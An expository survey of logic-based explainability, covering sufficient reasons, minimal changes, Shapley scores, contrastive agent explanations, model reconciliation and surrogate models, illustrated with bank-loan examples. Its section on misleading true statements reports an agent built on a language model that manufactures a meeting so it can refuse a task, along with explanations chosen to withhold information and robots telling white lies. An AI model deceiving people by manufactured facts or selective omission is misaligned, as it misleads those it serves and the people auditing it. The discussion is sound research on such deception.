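A minimal change is also only a set of features, without their new values. This omission matters only when a feature has more than two possible values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a rule list for recognising dolphins in which length can be 3, 4 or 5. An animal with no gills, few teeth and a length of 5 is classified as a dolphin. {length} is a minimal change for this animal because it would not be classified as a dolphin at length 4, though it still would be at length 3. Someone who wants to know how to change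 the decision therefore needs the new value as well as the feature.

If a model outputs a number, such as an interest rate, almost any new input will change it slightly, so Marques-Silva replaces "the same decision" with "an output within a distance δ of the original". The definitions still work, but someone has to choose δ. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the explanation may omit a feature that changes the rate by a quarter of a point.

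### Ben's refusal

Ben has a past default, a low income, no steady job and high debt. His trace has one line, "Rule 1 applied: refuse", and his default is enough for a refusal. But the refusal has two other sufficient reasons, because the bank refuses everyone with a low income and no steady job, and everyone with a low income and high debt.

Suppose the bank tells Ben only about the default. He waits until the default disappears from his record and applies again, but the bank refuses him again, this time because of his income. The first explanation was faithful, but it still misled him about what he had to do.

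His minimal changes are more helpful. He can get the loan by clearing the default and raising his income, or by clearing the default, finding a steady job and paying off debt. No smaller set of changes works. Each of the two sets shares at least one feature with each of his sufficient reasons:

| | {default} | {income, job} | {income, debt} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {default, income} | default | income | income |
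| {default, job, debt} | default | job | debt |

Any sufficient reason for refusing Ben must share at least one feature with any minimal change that would get him the loan. If they had no feature in common, Ben would still have all the facts in the sufficient reason after the change, so the bank would still refuse him.

Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every minimal change is sufficient. If such a set were not sufficient, the bank would grant a loan to some applicant who matched Ben on every feature in it. The features on which that applicant differed from Ben would then contain a minimal change with no feature in common with the set, which contradicts the assumption.

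Together these arguments prove that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every minimal change, and vice versa. This relation is called minimal hitting-set duality, and Marques-Silva notes that it builds on Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can derive all those of the other without consulting the model again. A feature appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal change, so "relevant" has the same meaning for both.

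### Dropping one feature at a time

To find one sufficient reason, a program starts with all the applicant's features, which are certainly sufficient, and tries to drop them in turn. Before each drop it asks a solver whether the bank could grant a loan to anyone who still had the remaining facts. If the solver proves that no such applicant exists, the feature goes. If it finds one, the feature stays. For Ben, the run looks like this:

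| Feature to drop | Facts that remain | Could the bank grant a loan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | low income, no job, high debt | No | Drop |
| income | no job, high debt | Yes, with no default and a high income | Keep |
| job | low income, high debt | No | Drop |
| debt | low income | Yes, with no default, a job and low debt | Keep |

The program reports {income, debt}. The order in which it tries the facts affects which reason it finds. If it tries income first, it removes income, then job and debt, because the default alone still guarantees refusal, and it reports {default}.

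One pass is enough because adding facts to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. If the program can't drop income from a set, it can't drop income from any smaller set either, so it never has to try income again. A classifier with 100 features needs at most 100 calls to the solver.

Before the solver can answer, a developer must translate the model into a logical formula. In a rule list, a grant rule takes effect if its conditions hold and no refusal rule above it applies. The formula for getting a loan from the bank is therefore "no default and high income, or no default and a steady job and low debt". The solver checks whether this formula and the remaining facts can all be true at once. Programs that do this for formulas made of true-or-false statements are called SAT solvers, and the best can often handle millions of variables.

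The same procedure finds a minimal change. The program starts by letting every feature vary, then tries to hold each one at its old value in turn. For Ben, it must let the default vary, because nobody with a default gets a loan. It can hold his income at "low", but then job and debt must both vary, so {default, job, debt} is a minimal change.

The proof covers only the method, so the program that implements it may still contain mistakes. In 2026, Marques-Silva reported that publicly available logic-based explainers could have bugs, and cited work on certifying their results.

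### From trees to neural networks

How long each question takes depends on the model. The bank's rules can also take the form of a decision tree:

```
past default?
  yes: refuse
  no:  high income?
         yes: grant
         no:  steady job?
                no:  refuse
                yes: low debt?
                       yes: grant
                       no:  refuse
```

A program can find the minimal changes that would alter a tree's decision without using a solver. For each path that ends in the other decision, it lists the tests that the applicant fails. Ben fails the default and income tests on the first grant path, and the default, job and debt tests on the second. If one list contained another, the program would discard the longer one. The remaining lists are all the minimal changes. The program can then build a sufficient reason by choosing at least one feature from each list and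 dropping any it doesn't need. This takes polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

Rule lists are harder to handle than trees. In a tree, each applicant follows exactly one path, so the program can deal with the paths separately. In a list, a rule takes effect only if all the rules above it fail, and they may fail in many combinations. The bank's four rules can be rewritten as a small tree, but a long list may need an enormous one.

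A random forest consists of many trees that vote. Marques-Silva gives a short proof that it can be hard even to find out whether a forest ever produces a particular output. The proof turns any logical formula made of *n* clauses, all of which must be true, into a forest. Each clause has a tree that votes yes when the clause is true, and another *n* − 1 trees always vote no. The forest outputs yes only if all *n* clause trees vote yes, which means the whole formula is true. A quick method that worked for every forest could therefore determine whether any such formula can be true, and nobody has found a quick way to do that.

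"Hard" here describes the worst case. Solvers often do much better on the models that people actually build, as the last column shows. Marques-Silva gives the following picture for finding one sufficient reason:

| Model | Worst case | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Fast |
| Rule list | Hard | Efficient |
| Random forest | Hard | Works with thousands of nodes |
| Boosted trees (trees whose outputs add up) | Hard | Works at sizes in practical use |
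| Neural network | Hard | Works up to a few tens of neurons |

In a common type of neural network, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. With 50 neurons, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

The figure for networks dates from 2022, but in 2026 Marques-Silva still saw no improvement since the first experiments of 2019. Researchers have instead weakened the requirement, so that the guarantee covers only inputs within a certain distance of the case. This makes somewhat larger networks manageable, but the explanation then means only that these facts are enough for applicants quite similar to Ana.

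### Why a tree path contains tests it doesn't need

A path through a decision tree can include tests that don't affect the decision, though people often treat the whole path as the explanation. The first test on Ana's path, for a past default, is superfluous because the other branch also leads to a refusal. It is at the top of the tree because the bank has to deal with defaulters somewhere, and every applicant passes through it whether or not it affects their result.

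In a larger tree, most of the path may be unnecessary. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of 100 warning signs and tests for them one after another. An applicant who has only the last sign follows a path with 100 tests. The last sign alone is enough for the refusal, so the other 99 facts on the path are irrelevant.

A better tree can still have the problem. Marques-Silva examines one for positions in noughts and crosses, produced by a program that searches for optimal sparse trees. One path tests five squares. It requires no X in the centre, top left or bottom left, and an X in both right-hand corners. Those two Xs are enough for the output, whatever the other three squares contain.

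In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva describes proposals to use readable models in place of complex ones as "largely discredited", partly because of such results. The proof does not support so strong a claim. Redundant tests show that a path is a poor explanation of a single decision, but a bank can still do three things with a tree that it cannot do with a large neural network: read the whole policy, look for a mistake in it and, using the path method above, quickly calculate a sufficient reason.

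### Shapley values

The most widely used explanation methods give each feature a score instead of selecting a set of them. One such method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which L. S. Shapley introduced in game theory in the early 1950s to measure how much each player contributes to a joint result.

In the version for classifiers, the players are features. Let υ(S) be the model's average output over all the cases that share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. If *m* is the number of features and |S| the number in *S*, then feature *i* gets this score:

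```
score(i) = sum, over every set S that lacks i, of
           |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!  ×  ( υ(S with i added) − υ(S) )
```

An exclamation mark after a number means the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to it. The formula is equivalent to fixing the features one by one, recording how much the average changes when *i* is fixed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents a counterexample that O. Letoffe, a doctoral student, devised in 2024. A tree has two features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output depends on the second:

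| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Feature 1 is enough to determine the output, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.5 with no features fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1.5 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

If feature 1 comes first in the order, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. These two changes average to 0, which is its score. Feature 2 raises the average by 1 when it comes first and leaves it unchanged when it comes second, so its score is 0.5. Feature 2 therefore ranks above feature 1, even though feature 2 is irrelevant and feature 1 determined the output. Changing the numbers in the first two rows can make feature 2's score arbitrarily large while feature 1's stays at 0.

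Part of the problem comes from averaging outputs such as −2 and 2, and it goes away in this tree if the model outputs 1 for "same as the case" and 0 for "different". But the problem can also arise in models that only output 0 or 1. Marques-Silva reports a check of all 65,536 such functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score. These percentages don't measure how often SHAP misleads people in practice, since most of the 65,536 functions look nothing like a rule that a bank would use.

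The traditional defence of Shapley values is that they satisfy a list of reasonable axioms. For example, two features with identical influence get equal scores, and a feature with no influence gets 0. Whether this answers the criticism depends on what "influence" means. In Ana's case, if a refusal counts as 1, a loan counts as 0 and all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, the scores are 0.32 for income, 0.23 for job, −0.18 for default and −0.06 for debt. The ranking is sensible, but her clean record gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant to the refusal.

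The negative score for Ana's clean record can be defended as correct. The bank refuses 11 of the 16 kinds of applicant, but only 3 of the 8 with no default, so her record did make a refusal less likely. The score measures how far a fact moved the expected result away from the average, whereas relevance concerns what was enough for the actual result. This defence is less convincing for Letoffe's tree. The score of 0 correctly describes two movements that cancel, but anyone who took it to mean that feature 1 was unimportant would be wrong about how the tree reached its result.

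Marques-Silva also keeps Shapley's theory. He blames the choice of average output as the thing to share out, and proposes giving each set a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. Ana's income and job then score 1/2 each, and her other two features score 0. Ben's default scores 7/12, his income 3/12, and his job and debt 1/12 each. Irrelevant features always score 0. But the program must check whether a great many sets are sufficient, so the practical version works from a sample of cases rather than all of them.

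### When there are too many reasons

Ben's three sufficient reasons fit in a letter, but other applicants may have far more. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and an applicant has all 20. Any 10 of them are a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 sufficient reasons. A list of the minimal changes would be almost as long, because the applicant would have to get rid of 11 signs and could choose them in 167,960 ways.

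The usual response is to report only a preferred reason, such as one with as few features as possible. A program can find it by using the duality. It proposes the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every change found so far, and the solver checks whether that set is sufficient. If not, the solver returns an applicant who matches Ben on those features but would get a loan. The features on which that applicant differs from Ben form another change, and the program repeats the search with that change included. In Ben's case, the program might propose income, and the solver might return an applicant with his income, no default, a job and low debt. The program eventually reaches {default}. This search is harder than dropping features one at a time, and Marques-Silva lists it as computationally hard even when the program considers only a sample of cases.

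The shortest reason may be the wrong one to give. For Ben, the shortest true reason is "You have a past default", but all he can do about that is wait for his record to clear. He might prefer a reason made up of facts he can change.

Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, argue that such preferences are easier to express with answer set programs than with SAT solvers. Their program for a decision tree selects some of the applicant's facts to leave open and follows both branches wherever the tree tests one of them. If the leaves it reaches give different decisions, the program rejects the selection. Otherwise it tries to leave more facts open, and those it cannot leave open are the sufficient reason. For Ana, it can leave default and debt open, since every leaf it then reaches is a refusal. A developer can add conditions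 by writing more rules. Takemura and colleagues found that their method had difficulty with large forests.

Whoever sets the preferences also has considerable power over what applicants find out. Suppose Ben's bank also refuses everyone from his postcode. The bank could set its program to prefer reasons without the postcode and tell him only about his default. The letter would be true and faithful. To discover the postcode rule, an auditor would have to ask for all the reasons, or ask whether the postcode belongs to any of them.

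### Applicants who cannot exist

The definition of sufficiency covers every case in *U*, including combinations of values that never occur. Suppose that nobody in the bank's area has a high income without a steady job. Ana's sufficient reason still includes her low income, because the reason has to exclude an imaginary applicant with a high income and no steady job.

To exclude such people, a developer can add background constraints, which are statements about which cases are possible. The guarantee then has to hold only for those cases. Under the constraint "a high income requires a steady job", everyone without a job has a low income, so nobody without one can get a loan. Ana's lack of a job is therefore enough by itself for her refusal. The number of minimal changes also falls from two to one, because she can't raise her income without finding a job first.

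But explanations that rely on a constraint can be wrong when the constraint is false. If a woman with no job and a large income from investments applies to the bank, rule 2 gives her the loan, so "no steady job" was not enough to decide the outcome. The explanation also mixes the bank's rules with somebody's beliefs about the local economy, and Ana cannot tell which is which. Constraints may also make the calculation harder. If they are complicated enough, finding even one applicant who satisfies them is a SAT problem, and even a decision tree can lose its guarantee of a fast answer.

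Another way to avoid imaginary people is to count only cases that have occurred, such as the bank's past applicants. Marques-Silva shows that a program can then find a sufficient reason in polynomial time for any model, even a large neural network, because it compares rows in a table and never has to look inside the model. However, the guarantee covers only the rows in the table. If everyone in the table who got a loan was a high earner with high debt, then "low debt" would count as a sufficient reason for refusing Ana. That is absurd as an account of the rules, but it counts because no one in the table with low debt got a loan.

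### Shorter reasons that are only probably enough

When a model has hundreds of features, a sufficient reason may contain dozens of them, though how long reasons get in real models has to be measured. One way to shorten them is to allow a few exceptions. A probabilistic reason is a set of features for which at least a fraction δ of matching cases, such as 0.85, get the same decision. Setting δ to 1 allows no exceptions and gives the original definition.

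For Ana, "low income" would be enough at this threshold. If all kinds of applicant are equally common, the bank refuses 7 out of every 8 with a low income. This shortens the explanation from two features to one, but leaves out her job. The only kind of low earner who gets a loan has a steady job, low debt and no default. Ana would qualify if she found work, so this exception matters more to her than the rule.

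Probabilistic reasons also lack the property that made it safe to drop features one at a time with ordinary reasons, which is that adding a fact to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The bank refuses 7/8 of people with a low income but only 3/4 of people with a low income and low debt, so adding the fact that Ana has low debt pushes the share below the threshold.

As a result, the simple procedure can return a set that is too large. Suppose it tries Ana's features in the order default, income, job, debt, with the threshold at 0.85. It drops default and keeps income. It also keeps job, because low income and low debt without it have a share of only 3/4. Then it drops debt and reports {income, job}. Job is now unnecessary, since income alone has a share of 7/8, but the procedure has already tested job and doesn't return to it. To be sure of finding a minimal set, it might have to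 examine a great many combinations.

The shares also depend on how common each kind of applicant is. If only 5% of people have a past default, and the other features are still evenly split and independent, the bank refuses about 76% of low earners instead of 87.5%. That is below the threshold, so "low income" is no longer a probabilistic reason, although neither Ana nor the rules have changed.

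## Algorithms and simulations: cutting an explanation down to fit the question and the listener

A sufficient reason leaves out facts that were not needed for the decision, but it doesn't depend on who is asking or why. A loan officer who wonders only why Ana failed rule 3 needs to know about her job, not her income. The problem is worse for programs that act over time, because a full explanation of one action can include goals, earlier steps and rejected alternatives. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that select part of an explanation based on the question, the cases that can arise, or what the listener already believes.

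### Why the agent took its own card

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, selects by the question. A BDI agent (the letters stand for belief, desire and intention) is a program that chooses among ready-made plans according to its goals and its beliefs about the world. A developer can lay out the goals and plans as a goal-plan tree. Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee:

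```
get coffee (choose one)
  kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    get a staff card (choose one)
      take own card
      take a colleague's card
    go to the kitchen
    get the coffee
  office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
  shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    go to the shop, pay, get the coffee
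```

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks why it took its own card. The algorithm climbs from that action to the top of the tree and collects reasons of three kinds:

- Desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips any goal at which the agent had to choose, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I wanted coffee".
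- Beliefs are the conditions that allowed the agent to reach and perform the action, plus the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- Preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, come from options that were available but that the agent passed over.

The climb produces six reasons:

1. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
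5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Now suppose the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree above both actions, which is "get a staff card". The reasons from higher up would have been the same if the agent had taken the colleague's card, so the algorithm drops them. This leaves only reasons 2 and 5, which are that the agent had its own card and preferred it.

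A different foil may not shorten the explanation at all. If the listener asks "instead of going to the shop?", the lowest common point is the top of the tree, so Winikoff's definition keeps all six reasons. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for one card over another, have no bearing on the choice between kitchen and shop. The algorithm keeps them because it selects mainly by position in the tree and doesn't test whether each reason distinguishes the two options.

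To find out how much the method usually shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, with two to five branches at each goal. He based these settings on a tree from earlier research. For every action, the program computed the full explanation and a contrastive one for each foil that the agent could have started on instead. A contrastive explanation is a filtered version of the full one, so it could never be longer. When full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, so the reduction grew with the length of the full explanation.

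This result is promising for large systems, but it depends on the mix of foils. The simulation included every possible foil, while people may ask mostly about close alternatives or mostly about distant ones. The simulation also measured explanations by their number of reasons, and a short explanation can still confuse someone if it omits a reason they needed.

### A foil the listener did not have in mind

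People often don't say which foil they have in mind. Winikoff's program can then keep every reason that matters for at least one possible foil. In the coffee example this brings back all six reasons, because the shop is a possible foil. A developer can instead have the program assume a foil, but it may be the wrong one.

In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a search-and-rescue drone has accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. This is true, and it would satisfy someone who had expected the drone to start charging at once. But the rescuer wants to know why the drone isn't guiding her, and the selection has removed the fact she needs, which is that the battery is low.

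In another scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "because I have a spatula". That answers "why didn't you toss it?" but not "why now?", because the program dropped the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks this mismatch may be why participants in his experiment preferred the full explanation in that scenario.

He recommends letting users name the foil themselves. Printing the foil in the answer would also help. The drone's explanation includes the words "instead of charging the battery", so the rescuer can at least see that it answers a different question from hers, but the pancake explanation doesn't name its foil.

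### Details that make no difference among the cases

Saribatur and colleagues select with a list of cases instead of a foil. A detail can go if the program reaches the same results without it in every case on the list. Their example is an answer set program that decides whether a flower has a scent:

```
needs_water :- habitat_water
needs_water :- habitat_mud
scent       :- spiky_leaves, needs_water, large_head
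```

A head counts as large if it is larger than the leaves. The list contains three flowers:

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spiky | Water | Large | Yes |
| 2 | Spiky | Mud | Small | No |
| 3 | Spiky | Sand | Large | No |

The definition uses a mapping *m*, which can simplify statements in two ways. Removal replaces a statement with "true", so that it drops out of the rules. Clustering replaces several statements with a single new one. Let *P* be the program, *F* the facts of one case, χ (the Greek letter chi) the list of cases, and AS the answer sets that a solver computes. The mapping is acceptable if the following holds:

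```
for every F in χ:  m( AS(P ∪ F) ) = AS( m(P) ∪ m(F) )
```

The left side is the result of running the original program and then simplifying its answer. The right side is the result of simplifying the program and the facts before running them. The two sides must match for every case on the list.

All three flowers have spiky leaves, so the mapping can remove that statement. Water and mud both lead to "needs water", so it can cluster them:

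```
needs_water :- habitat_water_or_mud
scent       :- needs_water, large_head
```

The explanation is now that flower 1 has a scent because its head is large and it needs water, as it lives in water or mud. The mapping cannot also remove the size of the head, because the simplified program would then give flower 2 a scent. Adding sand to the cluster would give flower 3 a scent.

The guarantee covers only the flowers on the list. A fourth flower might have smooth leaves, a large head and a habitat in water. The original program gives it no scent, but the simplified one does, and anyone who learned from the short explanation would make the same mistake. This could not happen in Saribatur and colleagues' experiment, because the list included the plants in the final test, but a developer rarely knows in advance every case a user will meet. The sufficient reason for flower 1 is safer in this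 respect because it includes the spiky leaves.

### Correcting what the listener believes

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the listener is mistaken about what the system can do. Explaining the plan in the system's own terms won't help her unless the explanation happens to address that mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes looking for the smallest correction to her beliefs that makes the plan look right.

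A planning program works from a model that lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow from it. The listener has a model too, which may differ. The plan looks right to her if it works in her model and she can find no cheaper plan there. In symbols, let π be the plan, *M* the listener's model and *E* a set of corrections, all of them true in the program's model. The explanation *E* is complete if:

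```
cost of π in (M corrected by E) = cost of the cheapest plan in (M corrected by E)
```

Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that can move up and down. It has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. The listener thinks that it could simply pick up the block and drive, so the tucking looks like a waste of time. She is unaware of three facts:

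- A: The robot can drive only with its arm tucked in.
- B: The robot can drive only with its torso lowered.
- C: Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot also has a separate "crouch" action, which only lowers the torso. With three missing facts, there are eight possible explanations, including saying nothing. The table leaves out picking up the block and putting it down, and uses the same cost for every action.

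| She learns | Cheapest plan in her model | Does "tuck, drive" look right? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drive | No, the tuck is wasted |
| A | Tuck, drive | Yes |
| B | Crouch, drive | No, the torso would still be up |
| C | Drive | No, the tuck is wasted |
| A and B | Tuck, crouch, drive | No, the torso would still be up |
| A and C | Tuck, drive | Yes |
| B and C | Tuck, drive or crouch, drive | Yes, as one of two equally cheap plans |
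| A, B and C | Tuck, drive | Yes |

The smallest explanation is A. To find it, the algorithm starts from the listener's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each change, it computes the optimal plan and stops if the robot's plan is just as good. To save time, it first tries corrections involving actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the listener would expect.

But this explanation can stop working if she later finds out about B some other way, because she will then think that the robot also needs to crouch, and its plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define an explanation that keeps working whatever further facts she learns. The smallest explanations of this kind have two facts. They use B and C, though A and C would also work. Their algorithm finds such an explanation by starting from the robot's model and looking for the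 largest set of differences that it can safely leave uncorrected. A listener who knows only B and C could still ask why the robot tucked its arm instead of crouching, because both look equally good to her and the explanation leaves out A, which is the reason.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on three standard planning domains. They created each listener by deleting random conditions and effects from a copy of the program's model. In a domain about stacking blocks, listeners lacked ten facts. The smallest explanations contained two or three of them, and the more durable explanations contained three to five. In a delivery domain, listeners lacked only five facts and needed four or five of them, so selecting facts barely shortened the explanation. The search also became slow as the number of missing facts grew, taking 18 seconds for one block-stacking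 problem with three missing facts and almost two hours with ten.

The simulated listeners could always work out the optimal plan, and they accepted every correction. A person may overlook a better plan or refuse to believe that a robot needs to tuck its arm. The smallest correction that is enough for a simulated listener could be too small for a person, or address a difference that she never noticed.

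The algorithm also requires the listener's model in advance. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for assistive robots because it would be cumbersome for users to supply everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where her beliefs differ from the robot's model. The prediction may be wrong, and there is no longer a proof that a correction based on it is enough. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) keeps the idea that a report should be a targeted update but doesn't model the listener. Its program instead combines information about the task from different sources, detects where they disagree and works out the current state.

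Another doubtful requirement is that the plan be the best possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need this. For hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Many listeners would presumably be satisfied to know that the plan works and that their own idea would not.

### Folding up a long proof

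A program that reasons by logic can print a proof of its conclusion. But a very long proof can be hard to understand even when every step is easy, as Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*. One remedy is to offer the proof at several levels of detail.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, do this for Consensus, a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing. Their program turns the proof into a graph and shortens it with three rules, each of which produces a new layer:

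1. "Flatten logic" removes restatements, such as "we were told X, therefore X", and steps that only join facts with "and".
2. "Flatten rules" removes the general rules that connect premises to conclusions.
3. "Filter knowledge" removes background facts.

Suppose a user tells the system that Paula is on a yacht and where the yacht is, and the system concludes that she is in a protected zone. The first rule deletes the repetition of what the user said from the explanation, the second deletes the principle that a person on a yacht is wherever the yacht is, and the third deletes the boundaries of the zone. The shortest version is that Paula is in the zone because she is on the yacht and the yacht is at a certain position, which a reader cannot check without knowing the boundaries.

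Blom and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of these explanations side by side, and analysed the ratings of 111 of them. Removing restatements made no significant difference to the ratings, and 65% of the people who rated that pair found no extra information in the longer version. Most other comparisons favoured the longer version, and many participants commented that the general rules helped them connect the facts. Opinions on background facts were mixed. Participants thought it obvious, in an explanation of a heatwave, that 35 degrees is more than 25, but at least one was glad to learn about the humidity in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma. The third rule removes background knowledge by type, so it treats both facts alike. The ratings measured satisfaction, and Blom and colleagues note that they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

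A program can also shorten a proof according to what the reader knows. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for proofs about ontologies, which are large formal vocabularies that define concepts in terms of one another. The reader lists familiar terms, and the tool hides the proof of any statement that uses only those terms. For example, someone who knows the terms "gland" and "sebaceous gland" doesn't need a proof that the second is a kind of the first.

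They tried this on 2,000 proofs from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of medical terms, using existing lists such as one for family doctors. The proof became shorter in 770 cases. In 91 of these it shrank to a single line, and in the other 679 the average length fell to between 68% and 93% of the original, depending on the list. The method assumes that someone who knows two terms also knows how they are related. This assumption is safe for glands, but a doctor can know the names of two diseases without knowing that one is a form of the other. Alrabbaa and colleagues say they still need to evaluate the tool with users.

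*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports a small study of ten people who often work with this kind of logic. The results suggest that no single level of detail will suit everyone. In one task, six found a condensed proof easier and one preferred the detailed version. In another, seven found the steps of a more detailed proof easier and two preferred the condensed one.

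### True statements that mislead

Each of these methods can give someone a false impression without making a false statement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that work with people, raises the possibility that minimal explanations are lies by omission, because they may rely on the listener's false beliefs. In the Fetch example, someone who has heard only fact A still thinks the robot can drive with its torso raised. If she later drives it that way by remote control, it may fall over.

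Whether this counts as deception depends partly on intention. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) gives the computer scientist C. Sakama's definition of withholding information. A speaker withholds information if they believe that a statement is false, do not say so, and intend the listener to believe it. The developers of the Fetch's explanation wanted it to be short, and did not want anyone to hold false beliefs about the torso. But if Ben's bank tells him only about his default so that he won't suspect the postcode rule, the bank is withholding information in Sakama's sense. The same selection algorithm could produce both explanations, so a reader can't tell the intention from the wording alone.

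The search for corrections can also produce outright lies if the program can choose a false statement because it is shorter. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by allowing only corrections that are true in the robot's model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked people about white lies, such as telling a teammate that a door is blocked when it isn't, because a true explanation would take too long. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* reports that lay people seemed open to lies that were sure to improve the team's results. It also warns that a robot with a faulty sensor might be wrong about what is best for the team, and that people may forgive a lie less readily than an honest mistake.

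An agent can create the true fact that it later gives as its reason. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents built on language models, which are not symbolic. In one example, an agent manages the schedule of Alice, who would prefer to avoid a colleague called Bob. The agent accepts a four o'clock meeting for her, then says that she is booked and cannot take on a task. When Alice has no such preference, the agent asks to move the meeting and takes the task. The meeting is real in both cases, but in the first the agent presents it as fixed.

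Omissions like these are hard to catch. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) cites research in which covert omission deceived people more effectively than lying, probably because people can check a false statement but not something they have never heard of. An auditor of a symbolic model can at least ask for all the reasons, but Ben would first have to know that there were others.

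## Computer measurements: how faithful an explanation is when the model is not symbolic

Most models in use are not symbolic. A bank that decides with a neural network, or with the combined output of several hundred trees, has no list of four rules to show Ana. Its developers can fit a readable model that imitates the complex one, translate the complex model into logical formulas and give them to a solver, or use a language model to turn formal results into prose. Researchers have measured how often imitations and other approximate methods produce false explanations, and how large a model a solver can handle, but there is less evidence on language models.

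### Fitting a readable imitation

The readable imitation is called a surrogate model. To make a surrogate tree, a developer runs the complex model on a few thousand cases and records its outputs. A learning algorithm finds the question that best separates the "grant" outputs from the "refuse" outputs, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats this in each group until the tree reaches a size limit. Because the tree is trained on the model's decisions rather than on who repaid, it should copy the model's mistakes too. The developer then runs both models on new cases, and the share on which their outputs agree is the surrogate's fidelity.

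A high-fidelity explanation may be of little use to the person asking for it. Suppose a bank's network reads bank statements and refuses everyone who pays rent. The developers, unaware of this, fit a surrogate that uses only the answers on the application form, which include the applicant's age but not whether they rent. Most renters in the area are young, so the surrogate's only rule is to refuse anyone under 30. The two models compare as follows on 1,000 new cases.

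| Applicants | Number | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters under 30 | 375 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Renters aged 30 or over | 25 | Refuse | Grant |
| Owners under 30 | 25 | Grant | Refuse |
| Owners aged 30 or over | 575 | Grant | Grant |

The models agree on 950 cases, so the fidelity is 95%. Erin, who is 27 and rents, asks why the bank refused her, and the bank tells her that she is too young. She waits three years and applies again, still renting, and the network refuses her again. The surrogate correctly predicted her first refusal but gave the wrong reason for it. It gives a false reason for all 375 of the refused applicants it covers and no reason for the other 25.

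A local surrogate is meant to do better by imitating the model only near one case. The best-known method, LIME (2016), makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, with the closest copies counting most. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME's many variants, including two that fit a tree instead of a weighted sum, LIME-SUP and LORE.

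Even a local surrogate can disagree with the model about the case it is supposed to explain. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that neither LIME nor a similar method, MAPLE, requires the surrogate's output to equal the model's for that case. This requirement can be written as w · x = f(x), where *x* is the case, *f* is the model and *w* is the surrogate's weights. Without it, a surrogate can put Erin's chance of a loan at 60% when the network put it at 20%, and then divide the 60% among her features.

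Surrogates are still in use. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for engineers, presents fitted trees as transparent approximations. It describes exact reasons as better suited to aerospace and structural work, where somebody has to certify the model.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues against using surrogates like the one Erin's bank fits. If the surrogate always matched the network, the bank could use it to make decisions instead of the network. Otherwise, some of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

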